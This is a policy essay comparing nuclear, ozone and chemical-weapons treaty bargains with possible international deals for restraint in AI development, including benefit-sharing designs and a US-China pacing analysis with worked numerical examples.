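*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, particularly if they also faced security threats. This held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists.

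In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow compared records of IAEA technical assistance, the treaty's own channel for nuclear help, with countries' weapons activity. They found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers the making and reprocessing of fuel, were more likely to have weapons programmes. In some cases, the IAEA was supplying skills relevant to weapons while also inspecting for diversion.

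Neither finding proves that the help caused the programmes. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and fuel-cycle training, so the wish may come before the assistance. Four scholars disputed Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) later argued the opposite. A civilian programme makes a bomb technically easier, but it also attracts inspectors and foreign attention and gives the country more to lose if suppliers cut it off.

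Civilian nuclear help can bring a state closer to being able to build a weapon, even as treaty membership makes it less willing or less free to build one. This combination is safe as long as the state stays in the treaty and inspectors have access. A state that leaves keeps its trained engineers and often its plants. Offering civilian help in return for membership therefore creates a commitment problem, because the leading states cannot take that help back.

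### India, North Korea and Iran

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its governments objected that the treaty permanently divided the world into states that were allowed nuclear weapons and states that were not, which Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, called "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. The complaint was accurate, since the treaty recognized only states that had tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. China qualified because it had tested its first bomb in 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India first tested in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

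Discrimination was probably not India's only reason, however. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would have forbidden tests by everyone, and India refused to sign that too. It also hasn't joined the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members. Indian diplomats can answer that China and Pakistan haven't joined the ban either, but that argument is about security rather than fairness.

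Supplier countries restricted nuclear trade with India for decades because it refused to join the treaty. In 2008, at American urging, they lifted most of the restrictions after India agreed to open its civilian plants, but not its military ones, to inspection. India thereby obtained much of what Article IV offers while keeping its weapons. The exception showed other governments that a valuable enough partner may get these benefits without giving up nuclear weapons.

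North Korea joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1985, largely because the Soviet Union offered it power reactors, which never arrived. Inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it declared, and in 1993 it announced that it would withdraw, then suspended the decision. Under a 1994 agreement, the United States promised two reactors and supplies of fuel oil in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme, so North Korea was offered a second reward for a promise it had already made. That deal broke down in 2002 over a suspected uranium programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

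North Korea remains the only country to have withdrawn from the treaty, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, which adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. That record is impressive, but North Korea showed that a state can prepare to build weapons as a member and finish the work after leaving.

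Iran has been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and says Article IV gives it the right to enrich uranium. It secretly built an enrichment plant, which exiles exposed in 2002. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement in 2005 and again in June 2025. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the day after the second finding, and the United States joined in later that month. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Iran still took part as a member in the treaty's review conference that spring. According to the United Nations' record, the American delegate there accused Iran of refusing inspectors access and enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose.

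A government could draw a dangerous lesson from these histories, that building a bomb works out better than staying in the treaty without one. India stayed out, built weapons and eventually got the trade. North Korea left, built weapons and has suffered heavy sanctions but no invasion. Iran stayed in without a weapon, and two nuclear-armed states bombed sites that were under inspection. But Iran did break the rules, and a member that had kept them would not have faced the same accusation. These are also three of the most troubled cases out of nearly two hundred. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil gave up their rivalry and joined later in the decade. Governments considering a bomb will still pay more attention to Iran than to Argentina.

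### Protest from inside: the ban treaty

Most states that dislike the bargain have joined it and stayed. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which forbids its members to have, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. *Will the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons affect nuclear deproliferation* (Rodriguez, 2019) found that the treaty's supporters were mostly low- and middle-income countries. *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) puts the number of states supporting it at 101.

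Nearly all of these states had already promised under the NPT not to acquire a bomb, so the new treaty requires little more of them. It is meant to stigmatise the weapons that others hold. The ban restores the equality that the 1967 cut-off removed, but only among states without nuclear weapons. Most American allies that rely on nuclear protection have stayed out, since joining would require them to give up that protection.

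Perera reports that the ban treaty's first review conference, in late 2026, reached nine decisions by consensus. The NPT's conference that year, which included states that would have to disarm, reached no agreement on substance.

### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 failed to adopt a final document, as did those in 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

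The immediate obstacle to consensus at the 2026 NPT review conference was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats as saying that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, judged that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. Russia, China and Iran blocked even the part on improving future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

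By then negotiators had weakened the section on disarmament. According to the United Nations, between the first draft and the fourth they cut references to the urgency of disarmament, to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, and to a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, which had expired in February. They also cut a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and criticism of states that were modernising or enlarging their arsenals. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the result.

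The failure of the 2026 conference is only weak evidence of a revolt by states without nuclear weapons. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that each of the last three conferences broke down over a single regional issue. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. Both are nuclear-weapon states, and a nuclear-weapon state was also a party to the 2026 dispute.

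### Does slow disarmament weaken compliance?

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, responded to the failure by telling nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep their promises while neglecting Article VI themselves. Supporters of this linkage claim see a broken bargain that the weaker side will eventually stop honouring. Scheinman (2021) describes sceptics as less sure that arms treaties between the great powers affect any other state's decision to seek the bomb.

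A rough comparison of arsenal sizes with members' behaviour suggests that disarmament does not strongly encourage compliance. The world's stock of warheads nearly doubled between 1970 and 1986, from about 38,000 to about 70,000, yet more than a hundred states joined or stayed in the treaty during those years. The stock has since fallen to about 12,000, with the fastest cuts in the decade after the Cold War. Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Iran and Syria all breached their obligations during this decline.

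Other changes complicate the comparison. North Korea, for example, lost its Soviet protector just as the superpowers began to cut their arsenals. Tension between great powers can also both slow disarmament and make other states want a bomb, so even a close match between slow disarmament and the spread of weapons would not show that one caused the other. Still, several members that feared an enemy are easy to identify, and it is hard to name one that built weapons mainly because Article VI went unfulfilled.

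The link between disarmament and cooperation looks stronger for rules that go beyond the original bargain. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme, the IAEA introduced a voluntary agreement in 1997 that gives them wider access. Brazil has declined it, and its 2008 defence strategy made accepting any further restrictions conditional on progress in disarmament. Brazil would also rather keep its enrichment technology and nuclear submarine project private, so disarmament may be a convenient reason to refuse. Egypt makes a similar link, staying out of the chemical weapons ban while Israel keeps its nuclear arms. Resentment of the leading states, or the excuse it provides, seems to make trailing states less willing to accept new duties and help with enforcement, but not often to make them break existing duties.

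A decline in cooperation between the leaders may be the more immediate danger. If Coe and Vaynman are right that joint pressure deterred the few states determined to get nuclear weapons, the treaty depends on cooperation between rivals who agree on little else. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition between the United States, China and Russia is eroding that cooperation.

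### Why paying laggards worked for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, produced a better result. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries made and used most of them and agreed to cut first, while developing countries that used little got an extra ten years. China and India, whose large populations were about to buy refrigerators, stayed out because they saw no reason to pay more for substitutes when richer countries had done the damage.

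In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, and by 2010 developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs. Donors have contributed more than $4 billion to the fund over some 35 years, a small sum for a worldwide change of industry.

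The members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and agreed to stop importing goods that contained them. Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this threat was central to the treaty's success. The threat grew stronger as more countries joined. A country might have tolerated being unable to sell its refrigerators in 10% of its export markets, but if it was shut out of 90%, it had almost no reason to stay out of the treaty. The restrictions also cost the members little, because their own manufacturers gained the business.

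Several conditions made the bargain over CFCs easier than the nuclear one. The leaders had strong reasons to act whatever the laggards did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if it acted alone, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. A few chemical companies dominated production and expected to sell the substitutes. Giving up CFCs also did not weaken a country's ability to deter an invasion, as giving up nuclear weapons could.

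A reactor supplied under the NPT brings its owner closer to a nuclear weapon, whereas the Montreal Protocol's fund paid to convert factories so that they no longer made CFCs. Donors paid project by project, so a country that stopped converting its factories stopped receiving money. The leaders also gave up CFCs, on an earlier timetable, so the laggards had no permanent inequality to resent.

Cheating was hard to hide for long, because CFCs escape into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012, and the next year others traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted producers, and emissions soon fell.

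## Offering access to AI in exchange for restraint

The Montreal Protocol's donors could work out what changes a refrigerator factory needed and pay for them. With AI, it is less obvious what to offer in exchange for restraint. Governments that trail in AI have asked for several different things, some of which would be far safer for the leaders to provide than others.

### What trailing governments asked for in 2026

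Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's debate in September 2026, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments outside the Western AI powers and China.

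Some wanted to help write the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that because AI will affect every state, every state should have a chance to shape the rules. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, demanded a stake for Africa. They had grounds for complaint, since a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the Global South, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*).

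Other countries wanted access to AI. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo backed a proposed fund to build up poorer countries' abilities, and its foreign minister told the Security Council that these countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

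India, Nigeria and Argentina put more weight on the freedom to make their own decisions about AI. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended every nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, rejected an approach that starts from the dangers: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance. Access to an American model would be poor compensation for a government that wants to build its own.

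Pakistan came closest to naming its terms for accepting restraint. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took the calls for pacing seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He was prepared to consider a norm of restraint as long as it did not become a way to restrict access to AI.

Finland and Norway, which also trail in frontier AI, asked for restraint without asking for access in return. This may be because rich countries can already buy AI products and pay for the electricity to run them. Their appeal, which 22 leaders supported at its launch, called for tests before release, independent evaluation and work towards an international institution. The United States, China and the United Kingdom did not sign, according to Mills.

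In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, no government offers to limit its own AI in return for what it wants. The governments are making opening demands, and the other side has hardly begun to reply. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### The November vote on a Russian draft

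In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every UN member, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Another 47 members abstained according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, or 42 according to Russian reports. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

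The draft covered only non-military uses of AI. It backed the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and affirmed the UN's central role in the discussion. It also stressed technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and the gap between rich and poor countries, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. None of these points would oblige a state to hold back a dangerous model.

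Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored Russia's draft UN resolution on AI governance. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026) in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета. Opponents included Canada, Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland.

The two sides explained the split differently. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies. It may have meant open-source technology, which some states had complained during the negotiations was getting too much attention. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussion there had begun. Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Russia's deputy ambassador,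 Dmitry Chumakov, replied that some states did not want the text to prioritise helping developing countries or to express concern about a few companies and states holding the technology.

The procedural complaints were probably more than a pretext, because some developing countries had similar reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the next dialogue, in May 2027.

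The vote also did not split countries by how advanced they are in AI. China, second only to the United States in frontier AI, voted yes, while Paraguay, which has no frontier developer, voted no. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, has more than 130 members, so many of them must have withheld their support. In February the Assembly had appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. A text written by Russia and co-sponsored by North Korea was likely to do worse, whatever governments thought of technology transfer.

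### China's competing offer

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. Mills describes it as a platform for coordinating policy and building capacity, particularly for the Global South. A separate Chinese action plan offers developing countries training and technical resources, and China's Xiong'an Vision, published in October 2026, calls for wider open-source cooperation.

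Membership of the organization would therefore offer a say in decisions and help with skills. This would meet the requests of Barbados and South Africa better than that of Bangladesh. A training course is useful but worth much less than a guaranteed quota of advanced chips, which China itself is short of. Membership would affect a government's decision on a restraint norm only if it brought something the government could not get elsewhere.

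Even a modest Chinese offer could weaken an American one. If the United States offers AI to a country on the condition that it sign a pacing agreement, and China offers something nearly as good without that condition, the country gives up little by refusing to sign. Gheorghe describes the superpowers facing the same kind of undercutting in the nuclear market.

Open-weight models have already permanently weakened this kind of offer. The best ones trail the best closed models by only a few months, so anyone can download much of what a leader might offer as a reward. Access to a closed model is worth only as much as its advantage over the best open one, which is small unless the leader has held back a far stronger model. Computing power is a better reward because it cannot be downloaded.

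### What a laggard can sell

Most states and companies that trail in AI cannot train a frontier model, so a leader has little reason to give them access to its AI in exchange for a promise not to train one, but they can offer the leader other things.

In exchange for access, a country that trails in AI can agree not to host developers who want to escape the leading countries' rules. If the leading countries slow down, such a developer needs a place with cheap power and a tolerant government, so a country that refuses to host it closes a gap in the norm even if it has no AI researchers. Trailing countries can also help with enforcement, since customs officers in a transit country can stop smuggled chips that the exporter has lost track of.

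A few states that trail in AI can also bargain with raw materials. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals in September. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but batteries use far more cobalt than chips do, so withholding it would hurt car makers before it hurt AI companies. A mineral producer might more easily negotiate for a processing plant than for a share in a frontier model.

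A close follower can offer to slow its own progress, which would let the leader slow down without losing its lead. Because that offer is valuable to the leader, the follower will ask for a lot in return.

### Five designs for paying

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, considers sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems and the money made from AI. Other proposals make such benefits conditional on following a safety rule, and they differ most in what happens when somebody breaks it.

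Sharing computing power can mean selling a country chips or letting it rent time on chips elsewhere. A government that owns the hardware can train models on its own data and in its own languages, and it keeps the hardware if relations with the supplier worsen. Renting gives it similar computing capacity, but the supplier can end the service within hours. The supplier can also see roughly how much computing a customer uses, which lets it notice a large training run.

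Access to models requires less work from the recipient's engineers. A health ministry, for example, can use a leader's best system without building anything. In return, the country forgoes its own frontier programme or helps to police the norm. The leader can cut off access, but by then the recipient may have distilled some of the model's abilities into a model of its own.

A joint laboratory would give laggards a share in the research itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, describes one such partnership, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would develop advanced systems and distribute access to them. Members might give up separate national projects. The laboratory could expel a member that breaks the agreement, but that member's scientists would take home what they had learned, as trainees did under nuclear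 technical assistance.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes restricting trade with states that are not certified. An international body would certify whole jurisdictions, checking whether each government enforces agreed standards on its own developers. Certified states would refuse imports that embody AI from uncertified states and restrict sales of AI chips to them. Membership becomes more valuable as more countries join, as it did under the Montreal Protocol, which also restricted trade with non-members. But testing a refrigerator for CFCs is much easier than finding out which AI model helped design a car.

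In a cartel, sellers agree to limit what they supply. In an AI cartel, the leaders would agree on how fast to advance and who may buy what, then offer outsiders some of the benefits in exchange for staying out of the frontier. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a one-sided version, in which a coalition of democracies would secure a lead, keep chips from its adversaries, and share the benefits of AI with a widening circle of countries that support it. A cartel that included China would be closer to the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe. Outsiders would probably get worse terms from it, because China and the coalition would no longer make competing offers.

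| Design | Laggard gets | Laggard gives up | Can leaders withdraw it after a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Its own computing power | Training above an agreed limit | Only future deliveries and repairs |
| Rented computing power | Capacity without hardware | The same, plus some privacy | Yes, at once |
| Model access | Use of the best systems | A frontier programme, or help with enforcement | Yes, apart from what it has distilled |
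| Joint laboratory | Knowledge and a share of results | A separate national project | Membership, but not knowledge |
| Certified trade | Chips and export markets | Freedom to regulate as it likes | Yes, if members act together |
| Cartel of leaders | Whatever the leaders agree to share | A chance to compete | Yes, unless a member defects |

Leaders in AI will prefer benefits they can withdraw, since those give the recipient a continuing reason to comply. But a leader can usually withdraw such benefits even when the recipient has complied, so greater control over the recipient makes the leader's own promise less reliable. A ministry that runs its hospitals on a foreign model, for example, has to worry about the next election in the supplier's country as well as about its own conduct.

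### Why China would refuse to slow down while its chips are restricted

These designs suit countries with little AI of their own. The most important deal would be with China, but *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, by the law and AI research institute LawAI, explains why the American terms under discussion would probably fail. LawAI wrote it shortly after Amodei's September essay, which combined tighter chip controls with an offer to pace AI development jointly.

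The argument concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to automate AI research. Export controls leave China with fewer advanced chips than the United States, but it can still look for algorithms that get more out of the chips it has, and AI can speed up that search. If China agreed to limit AI-driven research while the chip controls stayed in place, it would give up this way of catching up and would in effect agree to stay second. Refusing preserves some chance of a breakthrough, so LawAI calls acceptance "strictly worse" for China.

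An example with invented numbers can test that phrase. Suppose China values parity with the United States at 100, lasting second place at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. If both countries race, China has a 20% chance of reaching parity and there is a 10% risk of catastrophe. A deal cuts the risk of catastrophe to 2%.

| China's choice | Chance of parity | Risk of catastrophe | Value to China |
|---|---|---|---|
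| Refuse and race | 20% | 10% | 46.8 |
| Accept while chip controls stay | 0% | 2% | 39.2 |
| Accept and get chips on equal terms | 80% | 2% | 86.2 |

LawAI is right that refusing is better for China than signing under the controls, but calling it "strictly" better is too strong. If China put the risk of a race above about 25%, signing would be the better choice even without more chips.

The limit on AI-driven research would also bind the United States, which has more chips on which to run automated researchers and might gain more from them. If losing an unrestricted race would leave China facing a decisive American advantage, and China values that outcome at only 10, the value of refusing falls to 25.2 and China does better to sign. Whether LawAI is right therefore depends on which country China's leaders expect self-improving AI to favour. They should keep the option open if they think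 success will depend on clever algorithms, but they have good reason to want it stopped if they think computing power will matter more.

Under the less alarming assumptions, a deal would benefit China only if the United States changed the terms. LawAI proposes that the United States give China equal access to the world's supply of chips in exchange for accepting the limit. An agreement that capped both countries' total computing power would address the same grievance, though American companies would have to leave some of their data centres idle. China would also give up less under a short agreement with a fixed end date, since it would only delay the search for better algorithms.

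The United States gives up a lot in the swap. If the probabilities are the same and it values keeping its lead at 100, it gains only when it values parity at more than about 87. If the risk in a race is 20% instead of 10%, that threshold falls to about 71. An American government that regards the danger as a hoax will never make this trade, and President Trump has used that word, according to Dunya News.

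LawAI opposes lifting US controls in advance, because the United States could then no longer trade access to restricted chips for restraint. It also objects to using the controls to force China to accept permanent American supremacy, and cites the Cold War, when the superpowers negotiated limits that left them roughly equal. But the Soviet Union had largely caught up in long-range missiles before the two countries signed their first limits on them in 1972. The proposed AI deal would instead have the United States help China reach parity, and Congress would be much harder to persuade of that.

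Smaller agreements can avoid the problem. The United States and China can exchange information about AI accidents without either country giving up a way to develop the most advanced systems. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal between the two countries on AI incidents among September's developments.

### Why a leader may stop sharing

Even if the leader makes a generous offer and means it, the laggard has to consider what will happen once the leader is stronger. James Fearon set out the general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should leave both better off than fighting. One reason states may fail to reach one is that nobody can hold a rising power to its promise of moderation once it is strong, so its weakening rival may prefer to fight early.

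In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different explanations of war. The rising side can offer the declining side concessions now to avoid war, but bargaining breaks down if the declining side will lose more from the shift than those concessions can make up for.

The same reasoning applies to a laggard that can refuse a norm instead of going to war. Suppose refusal is worth 40 to the laggard, and the leader offers benefits worth 10 a year for five years, a total of 50, in return for restraint. After two years, the leader will be so far ahead that it no longer needs the laggard's cooperation, and the laggard will be able to get only 2 a year. The laggard should therefore expect 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 26, and refuse. Both sides may end up worse off, because the leader would willingly have provided the full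 50 under a deal that lasted.

AI could make this problem unusually severe, because a lead that grows through automated research might change the balance of power within a year or two. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage would not need anyone else's consent. Promises never to use AI to destroy a rival's deterrent have the same problem, with much more at stake.

A country far behind already has little leverage, so it has less to lose as the leader grows. Its main danger is that nobody makes it a serious offer.

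### How to make the promise last

The simplest remedy is to give the laggard more early on. In the example, an extra 14 at the start would bring the laggard's total to 40, and anything more would make accepting the better choice. This works only if the leader has that much to give, and chip factories cannot double their output just to meet the terms of a treaty. If the leader could transfer no more than 15 in each of the first two years, the laggard could count on 36 at most and would still refuse.

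Delivering chips early creates the opposite problem, since a laggard that has received them may stop complying. Instalments limit what it can gain by doing so. Chips suit instalments better than reactors do, because newer chips soon outclass older ones and a country that wants to keep up must keep buying. But chips don't lose their value fast enough to make the transfer safe. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation that training requires, so a government that broke the agreement and received no more deliveries would still become more capable for a while.

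Hardware could enforce part of the bargain. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, discusses chips that need a periodically renewed licence to keep working at full capacity. If the exporter issues the licences, it can punish a breach without seizing the machines, but the buyer can then be cut off as easily as someone renting computing power. An international body could issue them instead, under rules that require renewal unless inspectors find a breach, so that neither government could switch the chips off by itself. Both governments would still have to believe that the licensing system had no secret bypass, which would be difficult because each side's intelligence service would try to build one.

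States could also place some of the shared data centres in the laggard's territory. The leader could no longer shut down the service without losing its own equipment, so its promise of access would be more credible. But the laggard could seize the machines, so this arrangement suits countries that the leader already trusts.

A bargain is easier to agree on before anyone knows who will win. Suppose two developers with equal chances of winning a prize of 100 each promise to give the other 20 if they win. Each expects to pay 10 and receive 10, so both get insurance against losing at no expected cost. A contender with a 95% chance of winning expects to pay 19 and receive 1, which gives it much less reason to agree. The method therefore works for close rivals but hardly at all for most of the governments that spoke in September. The winner must also keep its word. Courts can enforce a company's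 pledge to share its windfall, but not the pledge of a state that has just gained a decisive advantage.

Every remedy that gives a trailing state or company real capability is open to the objection that it speeds up proliferation by adding developers who might be careless. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this danger for their joint laboratory. The transfer can do harm even if the recipient never formally breaks the agreement, because thieves can steal from even a careful government.

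Most laggards can be offered safer benefits. The World Bank thinks AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, Dunya News reports. Power lines are useful whatever happens to the AI agreement, the donor cannot switch them off from abroad, and by themselves they bring no one much closer to a frontier model. Chips for running finished models, rather than training new ones, would be riskier to offer, but the risk would still be moderate. China already has the power lines but lacks the advanced chips, so the government whose restraint would matter most to the United States is also the hardest to reward safely.

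## Refusing to give up an equaliser

Some governments would turn down chips, power lines and money alike, because they believe the forbidden capability is what keeps a stronger enemy away. An equaliser is a cheap weapon or method that offsets part of a stronger rival's advantage. A country that cannot afford battleships may buy sea mines, for example, and one that fears a nuclear-armed neighbour may stock poison gas. The case for refusing to give up an equaliser has four premises:

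1. The weapon offsets part of a stronger rival's advantage.
2. The norm would take the weapon away.
3. The rival would keep its own superior weapon.
4. Nothing else in the norm would make up for the loss.

If all four premises are true, accepting the norm makes the state less secure, and even a government that dislikes the weapon has good reason to refuse. Governments that argue this way usually leave the fourth unstated. Chemical weapons are the best test of this argument, because several governments made it openly and most of them later joined the ban.

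### Arab states at the Paris conference

In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to discuss chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but not its possession, and negotiators in Geneva were working on a treaty to ban both. President Reagan had called for the meeting after Iraq's heavy use of gas against Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Rebuff Arabs on Nuclear Issue*.

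Most Arab delegations insisted they should not have to give up chemical weapons unless Israel signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egypt's foreign minister, Esmat Abdel-Maguid, said that progress on a chemical ban was "tied to the conclusion of a parallel ban on nuclear arms", according to a chronology printed in the same bulletin as Kamal's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1989). The United States replied that the two subjects were unrelated and that linking them would delay a chemical treaty indefinitely. The Soviet Union also declined to support the Arab demand.

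Delegates settled on wording that both sides could accept. The declaration in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Act of the Paris Conference of States Parties* (1989) called for a chemical treaty on a "non-discriminatory basis". Its closing paragraph, on general disarmament, mentioned neither Israel nor nuclear weapons, but the Arab League announced the next day that the paragraph reflected its position on linkage.

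Countries outside the Middle East made the same complaint. India's foreign minister rejected a ban on exporting the ingredients of chemical weapons because it would favour countries that already had vast stocks. Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva, wrote that developing countries' greatest fear was another nonproliferation treaty "creating two classes of states". Developing countries would accept a restraint norm that applied to everyone but opposed an access norm. They had reason to worry, because the Soviet Union had confirmed a stock of 50,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and during the conference the US president's budget requested $85.4 million to produce two new chemical munitions and develop a third.

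### What Egypt, Iraq and Syria did next

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons and the factories that make them. The Independent's *States sign ban on chemical weapons* reports that most Arab states stayed away from the signing in protest at Israel's position, though Morocco, Algeria, Mauritania and Tunisia signed. Israel also signed but has never ratified the convention. Its counter-offer, in Peres (1993), *Address by Foreign Minister Peres at the Signing Ceremony*, was a Middle East free of chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles as well as nuclear ones, with each state able to check the others.

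Arab states then began to abandon their joint refusal, although Israel had conceded nothing. Saudi Arabia joined the convention in 1996, Jordan in 1997, Libya in 2004 and Lebanon in 2008. Egypt still has not joined. It helped to negotiate the convention and held a trial inspection in 1990, but it says it will not join until Israel joins the nuclear treaty, according to NTI's *Egypt Chemical Overview*. Egypt had ratified the nuclear treaty in 1981, so its signature on the chemical convention was one of the few things it could still withhold. Israel's policy has not changed in the more than thirty years that Egypt has withheld it. NTI also reports doubts about whether Egypt still has chemical weapons. If it has none, it is refusing in order to bargain rather than to keep an equaliser.

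Iraq gave up its chemical weapons because the UN Security Council ordered it to destroy them after it lost the 1991 Gulf War. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 2009, under a new government. By then it had no usable chemical weapons left to give up, so its accession is weak evidence of whether a state will give up a weapon it values.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of US air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other members helped to remove and destroy. International investigators later blamed the Syrian government for further attacks with chlorine and sarin, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended its voting rights. The rebels who overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 let the inspectors work again. Members restored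 Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had kept and never declared. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) says this was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

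### Did gas offset a stronger rival?

All three governments used gas mainly against people who could not reply in kind. Egypt dropped mustard and phosgene bombs on royalist fighters in Yemen between 1963 and 1967, killing about 1,500 people by NTI's conservative estimate. The fighters had no effective protection. Syria gassed rebels and civilians. Iraq gassed its own Kurdish population as well as Iranian troops. Only its use of gas against Iran, a much more populous country, looks like an attempt to equalise. A 1988 report to the assembly of the Western European Union, a defence alliance, concluded that gas had demoralised the Iranians but with only slight tactical effects.

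These governments were more cautious with stronger enemies. Iraq did not use gas against the American-led coalition in 1991. Egypt did not use it against Israel in 1973, and analysts cited by NTI disagree about whether this was because it feared nuclear retaliation or because it had less gas than outsiders supposed. Less than a week after the Paris conference, Israel's defence minister, Yitzhak Rabin, warned that Israel would hit back a hundred times harder at any country that attacked it with chemical weapons.

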